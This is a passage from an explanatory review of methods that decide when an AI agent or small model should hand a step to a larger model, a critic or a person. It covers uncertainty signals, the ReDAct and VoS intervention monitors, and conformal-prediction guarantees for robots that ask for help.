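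Shaikh also tested the approach on 257 short Python problems, using Qwen2.5-Coder models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. A statistical model estimated the chance of success from running averages of the token signals. Its AUROC rose from 0.51 at the start of an answer to 0.76 at the end. With a constant threshold of 50%, the program handed over 37% of the problems, on average 29% of the way through the answer.

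Accuracy rose from 62.3% with the small model alone to 74.7% with handovers. Handing over 37% of problems at random would have given about 69%. Handing over exactly the 97 problems the small model failed, 37.7% of the total, would have given 83.3%, with the larger model also failing 43 of them. Choosing by the signals therefore achieved roughly two fifths of the possible gain over random choice.

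The method generated slightly fewer tokens in total than the small model alone, because the program cut off answers that looked likely to fail. But the total doesn't account for the fact that each token from the larger model takes much more computation.

### Choosing the step at which to intervene

Piatrashyn and colleagues' ReDAct hands an action to a larger model when uncertainty passes a threshold. The researchers set that threshold to produce a target number of handovers per episode in 100 practice episodes. ReDAct does not calculate the chance of failure or compare costs, so the threshold controls how much help the agent gets, whether or not it needs that much.

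To test the signal, GPT-5.2 labeled 2,411 of the small model's steps as right or wrong. The token probabilities of the chosen action separated right from wrong steps with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71, compared with 0.60 to 0.68 for the token probabilities of the preceding reasoning. But in a grid world, even random handovers raised Qwen3-80B's success rate from 85.5% to 93.0%, while handovers guided by the best uncertainty measures raised it to 95.0%.

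A step at which the agent is likely to be wrong may not be the best step at which to help it. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1,864 runs by Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B in simulated apps, a household and a shop. They replayed each run up to every step except the last, intervened, and let the agent finish, which produced about 82,000 alternative endings. The four interventions were a prompt to reflect on the goal, feedback from a critic, an action chosen by a stronger model, and advice based on common failures.

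In the simulated apps, 14 measures of uncertainty together detected failing runs with an AUROC of up to 0.73 for Gemma and 0.71 for Qwen. They were much less useful for choosing the step at which to intervene. When the intervention was advice based on common failures, the best single measure's ranking of the steps in a failed run had a median correlation of only 0.15 with the actual benefit of intervening at each step. The measures that detected failing runs well were often poor at finding the right step. Intervening at a random step in a successful run lowered its score by up to 0.14 on average for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen, on a scale from 0 to 1.

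Li and colleagues trained a monitor, VoS, to predict how much an intervention at each step would change the final score. VoS intervenes only if the predicted benefit is above a threshold. The researchers set this threshold so that VoS would interrupt at most a chosen share of successful runs, between 5% and 30%.

VoS improved results in all 12 combinations of environment, model, and timing (during the run or by returning to an earlier step afterwards), by 7.8 points on average. It beat the best of five earlier triggers in 11 of the 12, by an average of 2.9 points. In the simulated apps, when the monitor could return to an earlier step, VoS raised Gemma's success rate from 69.0% to 73.4%. ReDAct's trigger and a version of VoS trained to predict failure instead of benefit both reached 69.3%. The difference between the two versions of VoS supports the earlier argument for ranking by expected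 benefit instead of risk.

VoS intervenes with advice based on common failures, without involving a person. The same approach could in principle learn when a user's answer would help, but it would need replays with and without the answer at many steps. It also needs the model's token probabilities, and it can return to an earlier step only if the actions taken since then can be undone.

### Guarantees for robots that ask for help

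None of these methods guarantees a limit on failures in real use. In an early attempt to provide such a guarantee, Ren and colleagues (2023) used conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask a person for help. A language model scores each of the robot's possible actions. To set a threshold, researchers collect tasks with known right actions and record the score of the right action in each. With 99 such tasks and a permitted error rate of 10%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest of these scores. On a new task, the robot keeps every action that scores at least this much. If exactly one action remains, the robot takes it; otherwise, it asks for help.

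If the new task comes from the same source as the 99 others, the score of its right action is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so that score has at most a 10% chance of falling below the threshold. When the robot acts alone, it is wrong only if the right action has been removed, so it acts wrongly on at most 10% of all tasks. This limit holds even if the scores are not calibrated, but with poor scores the robot keeps more actions and asks more questions.

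The limit applies to the error rate across all tasks. With a 10% limit, if the robot acts alone on 40% of tasks and all of its errors fall in that group, up to 25% of its independent actions could be wrong. The calculation also requires the right action to be on the list, and the overall success rate depends on the person answering correctly. On tasks with several steps, earlier actions affect later situations, so researchers have to calibrate on whole episodes rather than on separate steps. A change in the kind of work can invalidate the guarantee without any sign of it in the scores.

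Piatrashyn and colleagues point out that scoring every possible action can take too much computation when there are many. A coding agent, which can write any command or patch, has no complete list to score. ReDAct instead measures the uncertainty of a single proposed action, but gives up the guarantee. VoS limits how many successful runs it interrupts. Li and colleagues describe this limit as calibrated but not guaranteed, because they retrain the monitor after setting the threshold. The limit also covers only unnecessary interventions, so VoS could stay within it and still miss most failures.
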